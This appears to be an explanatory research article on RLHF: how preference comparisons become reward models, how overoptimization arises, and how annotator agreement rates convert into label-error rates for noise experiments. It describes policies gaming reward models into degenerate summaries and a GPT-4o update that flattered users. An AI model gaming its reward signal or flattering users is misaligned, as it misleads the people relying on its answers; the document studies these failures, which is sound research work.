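# Annotator disagreement in preference data and its role in reproducing reward overoptimization

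## How preference comparisons become a reward that can be overoptimized

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. These judgments are usually preference comparisons, in which a person, called an annotator or labeler, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these comparisons, train a second model to predict them, and then adjust the language model until the second model gives its answers high scores. OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. A well-known failure of RLHF is overoptimization, in which the scores keep rising past a certain point while the answers get worse. Annotators also often disagree about which answer in a pair is better.

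### From a choice to a score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts. Each prompt was a post, and the model answered with a short summary. One post came from a woman anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother had left when she was 14, and she was afraid of breaking down in front of her future mother-in-law. She was also struggling to get her bridal party together.

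A language model picks each word partly at random, so it produces different summaries of the same post. In summary A, the post's writer has doubts about trying on dresses and about whether her bridal party can get things done. In summary B, she expects to cry like a baby and offend her mother-in-law. Summary A covers more of the post but misstates it, since she never says she doubts whether to try on dresses. Summary B is accurate but leaves out most of what troubles her. Of seven labelers, four chose A and three chose B. Stiennon and colleagues selected this pair from ten disputed ones to illustrate the trade-off between accuracy and coverage, so it is harder to judge than most.

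The team gathered 64,832 comparisons for its dataset. To collect comparisons faster for InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) had contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, all from one person in one sitting, so the pairs are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together and treated them as independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

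A reward model takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single number, the score or reward. Both teams built theirs from a language model by giving it an output layer that returns a number instead of probabilities for the next word. Nobody specifies what number a given answer ought to get. The training data contain only picks, and the link between picks and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired contests from 1952 that also underlies chess ratings. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

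$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability that an annotator picks A is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%.

The formula can also be solved for the score difference, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. In the wedding example, the votes were 4 to 3 for A, so a reward model that matched them exactly would score A above B by log(4/3), about 0.29.

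Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. At a gap of 0.29, a vote for A adds 0.56 and a vote for B adds 0.85. This gap minimizes the total loss over the seven votes. If the team had asked only one labeler, the data would contain one pick and wouldn't show that labelers disagreed. The loss on that pair would keep falling no matter how wide the gap became, so only the other comparisons would limit the gap.

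The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. The formula also gives each answer one score for everybody. A four-to-three split among seven people produces a gap of 0.29 whether all seven find the pair close or two camps hold firm opposing preferences. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of an online course by the researcher Nathan Lambert, lists further ways in which real preferences break the assumptions behind a single score. They drift during labeling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

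### Optimizing against the score

Once the reward model exists, developers use it in place of the annotators and look for answers that it scores highly. The simplest way is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to the prompt, scores each one, and keeps the highest-scoring. This leaves the language model unchanged but takes n times the computation for every answer. A larger n means stronger optimization. The method can compete with more complex ones. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, best-of-64 sampling beat reinforcement learning for WebGPT, a model that answered questions with the help of a web browser.

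Reinforcement learning changes the model, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. This cycle repeats over many thousands of prompts without any person reading the results. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts with no human labels attached. To keep the policy from wandering off, both OpenAI teams subtracted a penalty from the score:

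$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, $\pi$ is the probability of that answer under the current policy, $\pi_0$ is its probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that is 100 times as probable under the current policy as under the starting model loses 0.46 points. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto one type of answer and keeps the summaries close to those the reward model was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues say explicitly that their penalty is meant to reduce overoptimization.

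The average of that log ratio, taken over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior diverges. Computed with natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. In an example from OpenAI, a procedure keeps drawing answers from the starting model until one falls into a chosen set. If each answer has a 1 in 16 chance of falling into that set, the KL divergence of the procedure from the starting model is log 16, or about 2.77 nats.

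Best-of-16 does something similar, since it returns an answer from roughly the top sixteenth of the distribution, but it is a little less strict. The standard formula for best-of-n is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For n = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats (from unrounded values), and for n = 1,024 it gives 6.93 − 1.00 = 5.93 nats, so drawing 64 times as many samples only about triples the drift. When OpenAI used reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization, true quality began to fall at around 10 nats. Best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to drift that far.

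Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives an upper bound on the true divergence rather than its exact value. Their counterexample is a model with only two possible answers, each with probability one half. Best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so improbable that n draws almost never repeat one, as is nearly the case for long free-form answers.

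KL divergence also measures only how far a policy has moved from its starting point. A policy can move far in directions that don't improve the score, and reinforcement learning typically produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n. KL divergence therefore works well for comparing runs only when they use the same method.

### The overoptimization curve

As optimization gets stronger, whether measured in nats, in n or in training steps, the reward model's score keeps rising. Quality by some independent standard also rises at first, but then peaks and declines. Overoptimization is the stretch beyond that peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) presents it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

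Stiennon and colleagues measured this curve using human judgments. They trained a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with more optimization the labelers' preferences fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their choices. One summary from the most heavily optimized policy, of a post by a man in San Jose who would like to learn gymnastics, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Other summaries in the sample repeat the same misspellings, question marks and closing plea for help, whatever the post was about, though they still convey its rough gist. The reward model had been trained on a fairly narrow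 range of summaries, which probably included nothing like these.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer numerical example, though its reward comes from a different kind of judge. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a weaker language model to supply the reward by checking each answer against a written list of criteria. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger model graded the same test answers. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

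Overoptimization does not show up in the training log of such a run. Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of the same course, distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new examples by the same measure, so a held-out test set exposes the problem. An overoptimized policy earns higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, so only a different measure can reveal that it has got worse. That measure is called the gold standard, and it is whatever the experimenters treat as the true preference when they check the optimized model.

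Human annotators are the obvious choice, but they are expensive. Estimating a win rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 comparisons, and that gives only one point on the curve. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model instead. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a pool of simulated annotators, which are language models prompted to choose between two answers.

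The choice of gold standard affects where the curve peaks and whether it appears to peak at all. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model validate nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. In Lambert's account, the training signal included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, offline benchmarks looked good, and users in side-by-side trials preferred the new version. Expert testers had said that it felt off. If the trial users' preferences had been the gold standard, the curve would have shown no decline.

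Not every flawed reward model causes true quality to decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple counterexample of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same constant. The ranking is still correct, so best-of-n picks exactly what the true reward would pick. Depending on the reward model's errors, more optimization can make true quality improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover. True quality declines only if the reward model overrates the answers that optimization selects.

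Errors of that kind could arise because a reward model has limited capacity and sees few comparisons, drawn from a narrow range of text. They could also come from contradictory labels. Three of the seven people who read the wedding summaries disagreed with the other four about which was better, and a dataset with many such pairs would train the reward model in conflicting directions. Yet the medical model of Yang and colleagues showed the same kind of rise and fall with one fixed judge and one fixed list of criteria per question, and no pool of annotators to disagree. Annotators do disagree, and policies trained on their choices do overoptimize, but it is unclear whether the disagreement causes the fall in the curve.

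## Measuring agreement and converting it into an error rate

To test whether disagreement causes overoptimization, researchers can start with clean labels, reverse some at random, and see whether the curve changes. The share they reverse should reflect how people label, so they usually base it on an agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two annotators choose the same answer. When two annotators disagree, only one is wrong, so 75% agreement doesn't mean that each gets 25% of comparisons wrong. Agreement rates also depend heavily on how researchers count the votes.

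### What an agreement rate counts

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons, but they drew about 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool. Agreement rates come from shared questions like these, so they depend on which pairs are shared. In their data, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same trained policy, to about 85% for the most proficient labelers on the easiest pairs, where one summary came from a model and the other from a human.

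Filtering the data also changes the rate. The public version of HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers from NVIDIA, excludes samples with high disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) restored them for *Diverging Preferences*, a study of why annotators disagree. Researchers also filter annotators, as Dubois and colleagues did when they tested 34 crowdworkers and kept the 16 who agreed with the authors more than 70% of the time.

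The agreement rate also depends on whether researchers compare labelers with each other or with the majority. The seven labelers who read the wedding-dress summaries split four to three. Of their 21 possible pairs, 9 agree (six among the four who chose A and three among the three who chose B), which is 43%. Four of the seven labelers, or 57%, match the majority's choice. Part of that increase is artificial because each labeler's own vote counts toward the majority. Dubois and colleagues avoided this by comparing a held-out annotator with the majority of three others. Even so, a majority is usually a more reliable reference than one person. In the OpenAI data, a single labeler matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the most common answer among three labelers matched it 77% of the time.

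The treatment of ties can change the agreement rate more than any of these factors. MT-bench is a set of 80 questions for comparing chat assistants, and its 58 human labelers, mostly graduate students, could call a pair of answers a tie. According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), two labelers gave the same verdict on 63% of first-turn comparisons when ties counted as verdicts, and on 81% when comparisons with a tie vote were excluded. Guessing would produce 33% agreement with three options and 50% with two, which accounts for part of the difference. The rest has to do with the excluded comparisons, which include every disagreement over whether a pair was tied and many of the closest pairs. Judging by the paper's counts, at least one labeler called a tie in 242 of the 721 comparisons, and both did in only about a quarter of those. Stiennon and colleagues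 also excluded comparisons in which someone was indifferent. Dubois and colleagues made their annotators choose, so anyone without a preference had to pick arbitrarily.

Many annotators also record how strongly they prefer an answer, and researchers have to decide how to use that information. Stiennon and colleagues collected confidence on a nine-point scale but ignored it when they computed agreement. In MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair, people could call an answer slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if its annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was significant. By that rule, 39% of the pairs diverged. Requiring a significant preference on each side lowers the figure to 11%.

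A pair counts as divergent in these percentages if even one of the four annotators dissents, so subtracting them from 100% does not give how often two annotators agree. If four annotators each err independently 15% of the time, any two of them agree on 74.5% of pairs, but all four agree on only 52%.

### Correcting for chance

Chance-corrected statistics put the level of agreement that guessing would produce at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. As Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, the best-known ones share a formula:

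$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}.$$

Here $A_o$ is the raw agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa estimates $A_e$ from how often each annotator uses each label. If two annotators each pick the first-listed answer half the time, then by chance they would both pick the first on a quarter of comparisons and the second on another quarter, so $A_e$ is 0.5. With balanced labels like these, a raw agreement of 72.6% gives a kappa of (0.726 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.45.

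For the same raw agreement, kappa is lower when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators compare a new model with an old one, and each prefers the new model 80% of the time. If the data record which model won, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and 72.6% raw agreement gives a kappa of only 0.14. If the order of the answers is random and the data record whether the first or second answer won, the labels are balanced and the same votes give a kappa of 0.45. A kappa for preference data therefore means little unless the researchers say what the labels were.

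Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It pools everyone's labels to estimate chance and can handle any number of annotators, missing labels and disagreements of different sizes. For two annotators and two labels it usually comes out close to kappa. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. One of them labels 30 as statements and the other 40. Kappa is 0.348, and alpha works out at 0.344.

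*Rating Roulette* (2025) reports a raw agreement of 0.827 among MT-bench's human judges but an alpha of only 0.478, and warns that raw agreement can mislead because it doesn't correct for chance agreement. Chance alone doesn't explain the gap, because with two equally common labels, 82.7% agreement corresponds to an alpha of about 0.65. The alpha may also include ties that the raw figure leaves out. With ties included, MT-bench's creators reported agreement of 63% for the first turn and 67% for the second. If the three verdicts are equally common, those rates correspond to alphas of about 0.45 and 0.51, and 0.478 is almost exactly halfway between them.

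Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike. Weighted kappa charges more for bigger ones, and the quadratic version charges the square of the distance between the two ratings:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}.$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that the first annotator rates i and the second rates j, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose the scale has five steps, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better", with a tie in the middle. Two annotators who agree on the winner but not on the strength are one step apart, which gives a penalty of 1. If they prefer opposite answers, the penalty is 4 when both preferences are slight and 16 when both are significant.

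Suppose two annotators always agree on the winner, never declare a tie, and call the difference slight or significant at random. Their kappa is 1 if strength is ignored, 0.33 if the four ratings they use are treated as unrelated labels, and 0.9 with quadratic weighting. Zhang and colleagues report quadratic-weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Both are low, but neither is directly comparable with the plain kappa of 0.45 above.

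### From agreement to error

To get from agreement to error, assume that every comparison has a correct answer and that each of two annotators independently gets it wrong with probability e. They agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − e)², or if both are wrong, which has probability e². With only two answers to choose from, two wrong annotators necessarily pick the same one. The agreement rate is therefore

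$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e),$$

and solving for e, with e below one half, gives

$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}.$$

For 75% agreement, the error rate e is 14.6%. The annotators disagree on 25% of comparisons, and each is wrong on half of those, or 12.5% of all comparisons. Both are wrong on another 2.1%, which count as agreement. With balanced labels, Cohen's kappa is 2A − 1, so a kappa of 0.45 corresponds to an error rate of about 16%.

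If an experimenter instead uses the 25% disagreement rate as the flip rate, reversing 25% of correct labels, two sets of labels made this way agree on only 62.5% of comparisons. The last column of the table shows the effect of this mistake at other levels of agreement.

| Agreement between two annotators | Kappa, balanced labels | Error rate of each annotator | Agreement if the disagreement rate becomes the flip rate |
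|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.30 | 22.6% | 54.5% |
| 70% | 0.40 | 18.4% | 58.0% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 14.6% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 11.3% | 68.0% |
| 85% | 0.70 | 8.2% | 74.5% |

Researchers often treat a disagreement rate as an error rate. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023), which tested combinations of several reward models, noted that human annotators often disagree around 25% of the time and mislabeled 25% of its dataset to simulate this. Two annotators with that error rate would disagree on 37.5% of comparisons, so the noise is too high for a disagreement rate of 25%. It is still plausible for a difficult task, because the paper also cites human agreement rates of 60% to 75%, and the implied agreement rate of 62.5% is within that range.

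*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) defines a noisy preference as one that differs from the ground truth, and lists a noise rate of 19% to 37% for the people who labeled MT-bench. Those figures are 100% minus the agreement rates of 81% and 63%. By the formula, 81% agreement implies an error rate of about 11%. The 63% figure includes ties, so it needs a version with three options. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes a standard one, the one-coin model, in which an annotator has the same chance of being right on every item and, when wrong, picks each wrong label equally often. With three labels, it gives an error rate of about 22%. The range of 19% to 37% therefore becomes roughly 11% to 22%. Gao, Alon and Metzler found that extra noise did more damage when noise was already high, so the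 difference could matter a good deal in a simulation.

There is one case in which the disagreement rate equals the error rate, namely when the reference is never wrong. If two annotators have different error rates, the formula becomes

$$2A - 1 = (1 - 2e_1)(1 - 2e_2),$$

and with $e_1$ = 0 and 75% agreement, $e_2$ is 25%. Researchers sometimes treat their own labels as such a reference, but they make mistakes as well. On one subset of the OpenAI data, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which implies that each of them erred on about 16% of pairs. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, so the labelers' own error rate would be about 10%. Taken literally, the labelers were more accurate than the people who trained them. The standard errors on the two agreement rates are 4 and 2 points, however, so the two groups could easily have been equally accurate.

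A majority vote is a better reference, but it is also fallible. A majority of three is wrong when at least two of the three are wrong. If all three have error rate e, this happens with probability

$$m = 3e^2(1-e) + e^3 = 3e^2 - 2e^3,$$

and a fourth annotator agrees with the majority with probability (1 − e)(1 − m) + em. In AlpacaFarm, the simulation framework that Dubois and colleagues built, a held-out person agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time. An error rate of 26% reproduces this, since the majority is then wrong about 17% of the time and the formula gives 66%. Mistaking 66% for agreement between two individuals would give an error rate of 22%, and reading the disagreement as error would give 34%.

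AlpacaFarm offers a partial check on this arithmetic. Its pool of simulated annotators disagreed with its own majority of three at a rate of 0.26, which corresponds to an error rate of about 20%. For training, AlpacaFarm then replaced half of all labels with coin tosses, which flipped 25% of the labels because half of the tosses matched the original. Some flips correct an existing error, so the new error rate should be 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.25, or 35%. The formula then predicts a disagreement rate of 0.43, which matches the measured rate. The rate for human annotators was 0.35. By this arithmetic, a flip rate of roughly 10% to 12% would have brought the simulated pool to the human level.

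### Where the conversion breaks down

The formula gives every pair the same error rate, although some pairs are harder than others. On MT-bench, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two models compared were nearly equal in quality, and almost always when one was much better. A single value of e also combines three sources of labeling error that *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates: item difficulty, the annotator's lasting tendencies and noise that varies from session to session.

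Suppose that half of the pairs are easy and everyone labels them correctly, while the other half are so hard that annotators choose at random. Two annotators agree on all of the easy pairs and half of the hard ones, or 75% overall. The formula gives an error rate of 14.6%, which is wrong for both groups. The true rate is 0% on easy pairs and 50% on hard ones. The average is 25%, which equals the disagreement rate in this case. But reversing 25% of all labels at random would still simulate these annotators poorly, because it would mislabel a quarter of the easy pairs and lower agreement to 62.5%. An experimenter would instead have to randomize the labels on the hard pairs and keep the correct labels on the easy ones.

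This example is an extreme case. If annotators err independently and do no worse than chance on any pair, their average error rate lies between the formula's figure and the disagreement rate. When agreement is 75%, that range is 14.6% to 25%. The upper limit holds because two annotators with error rate e on a pair disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which is at least e when e is at most one half. The lower limit holds because disagreement grows more slowly as e rises, so concentrating a given number of errors on fewer pairs produces less disagreement than spreading them evenly.

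The same limits can help check published noise estimates. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, are noisy. If so, two independent annotators would agree on only 52% to 61% of its comparisons.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) proposed the split into easy items and coin tosses in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*. Under their model, kappa estimates the share of easy items when the labels are equally common. In the example above, kappa is 0.5 and half the pairs are easy. They also point out that hard items probably cluster, because certain combinations of features make an item hard. Learning algorithms are known to tolerate uniform random flips, but clustered errors can form a pattern that a model learns.

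The AlpacaFarm check can't distinguish the coin-toss model from equal difficulty. If all of the simulated pool's disagreement came from coin tosses on hard pairs, the predicted rate after flipping would be 0.42 instead of 0.43. The labels from Stiennon and colleagues are more informative, because a majority vote helps only if individual labelers do better than chance on the pairs they dispute. Labelers agreed with each other and with the researchers about 72% of the time. Taking the majority of three labelers would leave agreement with the researchers at 72% if all of the disagreement came from coin tosses, but would raise it to 78% if all pairs were equally difficult. An even mix of pairs with 5% and 35% error rates would raise it to about 75%. The actual figure was 77%, so coin tosses can't explain all of the disagreement, unless the sample was so small that the five-point gain could be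 luck. The paper gives no standard error for this comparison.

Independence is harder to check, because annotators who make the same mistake agree with each other. If every annotator wrongly prefers a long, confident answer on 10% of pairs, and each errs independently one time in six on the rest, overall agreement is again 75% and the formula again gives 14.6%, but each annotator is wrong on 25% of comparisons. If the shared mistakes were more common, the error rate could exceed the disagreement rate. Dubois and colleagues found that people preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and answers with lists 69% of the time. Longer answers may often be better, so these preferences are not necessarily mistakes, but when they are, annotators will tend to share them. Labelers can also influence each other directly. Those working for Stiennon and colleagues discussed difficult comparisons in a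 shared chat room, and the researchers showed them cases on which they had disagreed.

The derivation also requires each comparison to have a correct answer, and some disputed comparisons do seem to have one. OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 95% of comparisons after discussing them, compared with 65% to 80% without discussion, though people may also give way without being persuaded. On MT-bench, labelers whose choice differed from GPT-4's called its judgment reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their own in only 34%, so they often kept their choice while accepting that the opposite one was defensible.

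Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by hand. They attribute more than 75% of disagreements at least partly to factors such as vague prompts, length and technical level. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The two answers were 356 and 53 words long, and which is better depends largely on how much the reader wants to read. Errors in the answers, including made-up facts, contributed to disagreement in 14% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 24% of those in HelpSteer2.

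For a pair like that, the formula still gives a value for e, but e is the share of people who hold the minority preference rather than an error rate. If 15% of people prefer the short answer and 85% the long one, two people chosen at random agree 74.5% of the time. They would agree equally often if everyone preferred the long answer and mislabeled the pair 15% of the time. An experimenter who simulates the first case with random label flips is treating the minority's preference as a mistake.

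## Agreement rates reported for preference datasets

Most published agreement rates for preference comparisons lie between about 60% and 80%. By the conversion formula, two annotators who agree 60% of the time each mislabel about 28% of comparisons, compared with about 11% at 80% agreement. An experimenter can therefore use published data to justify very different noise levels. Some of the spread comes from differences in the annotators and their task, and the rest from whom the researchers compared, which pairs they used and what they discarded before calculating agreement.

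### InstructGPT and Anthropic's helpful-harmless data

OpenAI's summarization project set the standard for later ones, with agreement of 72% between labelers and 73% between researchers.

For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked answers to prompts that came mostly from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues report that these training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. Held-out labelers, who produced no training data and were hired to check whether InstructGPT suited other people too, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues called these rates "quite high" given the task's complexity. The prompts ranged from requests for baby names to requests for essay outlines, some touched on controversial subjects, and about 8% were tagged "ambiguous". The contractors still agreed about as often as OpenAI's researchers had on summarization alone.

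The implied error rates are 16% for the training labelers and 13% for the held-out ones. The labeling interface encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, and Ouyang and colleagues don't say how they counted ties in the agreement rates. If they counted ties as a third verdict, the one-coin model gives the same error rates to the nearest percent.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers labeled about 320 of the crowdworkers' comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. They called this "poor" compared with OpenAI's two projects. The crowdworkers had made the comparisons while chatting with a language model, choosing between two possible replies at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply.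 Others tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful one.

Bai and colleagues did not select workers for agreement. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers spot-checked what these workers wrote in the conversations, assuming that people who write well and ask interesting questions also judge answers well. They mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks. They didn't expect workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies containing links that didn't work.

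The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers is commonly interpreted in two ways. If both groups made mistakes equally often, each mislabeled about 25% of the comparisons. If the researchers never erred, the crowdworkers mislabeled 37%. The crowdworkers' true error rate is probably between these. OpenAI's researchers had an implied error rate of 16%, and if Anthropic's were equally accurate, the crowdworkers mislabeled about 31%.

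With 320 comparisons, the standard error is almost 3 points, so the underlying agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 68%. Under the equal-error reading, that range corresponds to error rates from 30% down to 20%. Bai and colleagues also suspect the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

The InstructGPT figure measures how often labelers agree with each other, while the Anthropic figure measures how often researchers agree with crowdworkers, so the 10-point gap doesn't show that Anthropic's workers were worse than OpenAI's. People who have learned the same detailed instructions can agree with each other and still disagree with the researchers. In the summarization project this made little difference, since labelers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time across the training data,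 almost exactly as often as with each other. That 73% is the fairest comparison for Anthropic's 63%, because both measure agreement with researchers.

The remaining gap may come more from the comparisons than from the workers. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the questions themselves and knew what they wanted, while a researcher reading the conversation later had to guess. Some of the 37% disagreement could therefore come from researchers misunderstanding the questions. The replies were also often close in quality. For almost 40% of the comparisons in Anthropic's main dataset, a reward model filtered several sampled replies, most often 16, before the worker saw any. Bai and colleagues note that high-quality replies are harder to tell apart. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, so their comparisons included the best answer against the worst as well as answers close in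 rank.

### Later datasets

Dubois and colleagues screened AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers for agreement, but the workers' implied error rate of 26% is still close to the one implied by Anthropic's figure if annotators are assumed to err equally often.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) shows that agreement depends on what annotators are asked. Crowdworkers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons. When they had to give one overall preference, agreement was 61.65%. If these were all two-way choices, the implied error rates are 19%, 21% and 26%. Inspectors who checked 10% of the labels approved less than 80% of the overall preferences, compared with at least 90% of the separate judgments. In one pair from the related dataset *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), answer A is more helpful and answer B is more harmless. Two workers can agree on both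 points and still choose different winners because they weigh help and harm differently.

Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, report some of the highest raw agreement. They asked three doctoral students to judge 300 pairs of Chinese answers and let them declare ties. The three possible pairings of students agreed on 76.67%, 78.67% and 80.00% of the comparisons. Three rates are enough to solve for three separate error rates. In the one-coin model with three verdicts, annotators 1 and 2 satisfy

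$$\frac{3A_{12} - 1}{2} = \left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}e_1\right)\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}e_2\right),$$

and the other two pairings give equations of the same form. The solution is 14% for the first student, 10% for the second and 12% for the third. GPT-4's verdicts give the same ranking. It agreed with the second student 89% of the time, with the third 84% and with the first 79%.

Easy pairs probably raised the students' agreement rate. The answers came from 65 language models, the largest with several hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, so one answer in a pair may often have been plainly better. Six language models that judged the same pairs agreed with each other 90% to 96% of the time, more than any two of the students did. This doesn't mean the models were more accurate, since they may share biases.

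*SHARD* (2026) checked a language model's judgments against human ones. Three crowdworkers compared the answers in each of 50 samples, choosing A, B or a tie, and their kappa for helpfulness was 0.48. All three gave different verdicts on only one sample, which the paper cites as evidence that a clear majority almost always exists. But three people guessing at random would also produce a majority 78% of the time. If the verdicts are equally common, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to 65% raw agreement and an error rate of about 20%.

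Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Weighted kappas combine disagreement about which answer is better with disagreement about how much better it is, so they can't be converted into label error rates without the underlying ratings. HelpSteer2 has a lower share of diverging pairs than MultiPref (24% compared with 39%) but a higher share in which annotators significantly preferred opposite answers (15% compared with 11%).

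The HelpSteer2 figure also depends on how researchers derive a preference. Annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues subtracted one score from the other. The HelpSteer2 project also asked annotators to choose the better answer directly, on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.489 for these direct choices. Subtraction can miss a preference, because someone who gives both answers a 3 may still prefer one. Annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

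### Agreement after filtering

The highest figures come from filtered data. Wang and colleagues had three to five people label each pair. They kept the three ratings closest to each other and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. This raised the weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. They then dropped pairs whose average rating rounded to zero, which raised it to 0.878. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, applied the same spread filter to a dataset of 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 annotators and report 0.890, which they attribute to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering.

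Filtering alone could produce numbers nearly this high. If three people rated every pair at random, with all six ratings equally likely, their ratings would span two points or less on 28% of pairs. On those pairs, their weighted kappa would be about 0.83, or 0.76 if −1 and 1 count as one step apart instead of two. When five people rate a pair, the filter can't remove it, because at least three of them must favor the same answer, and three ratings on the same side of zero never span more than two points.

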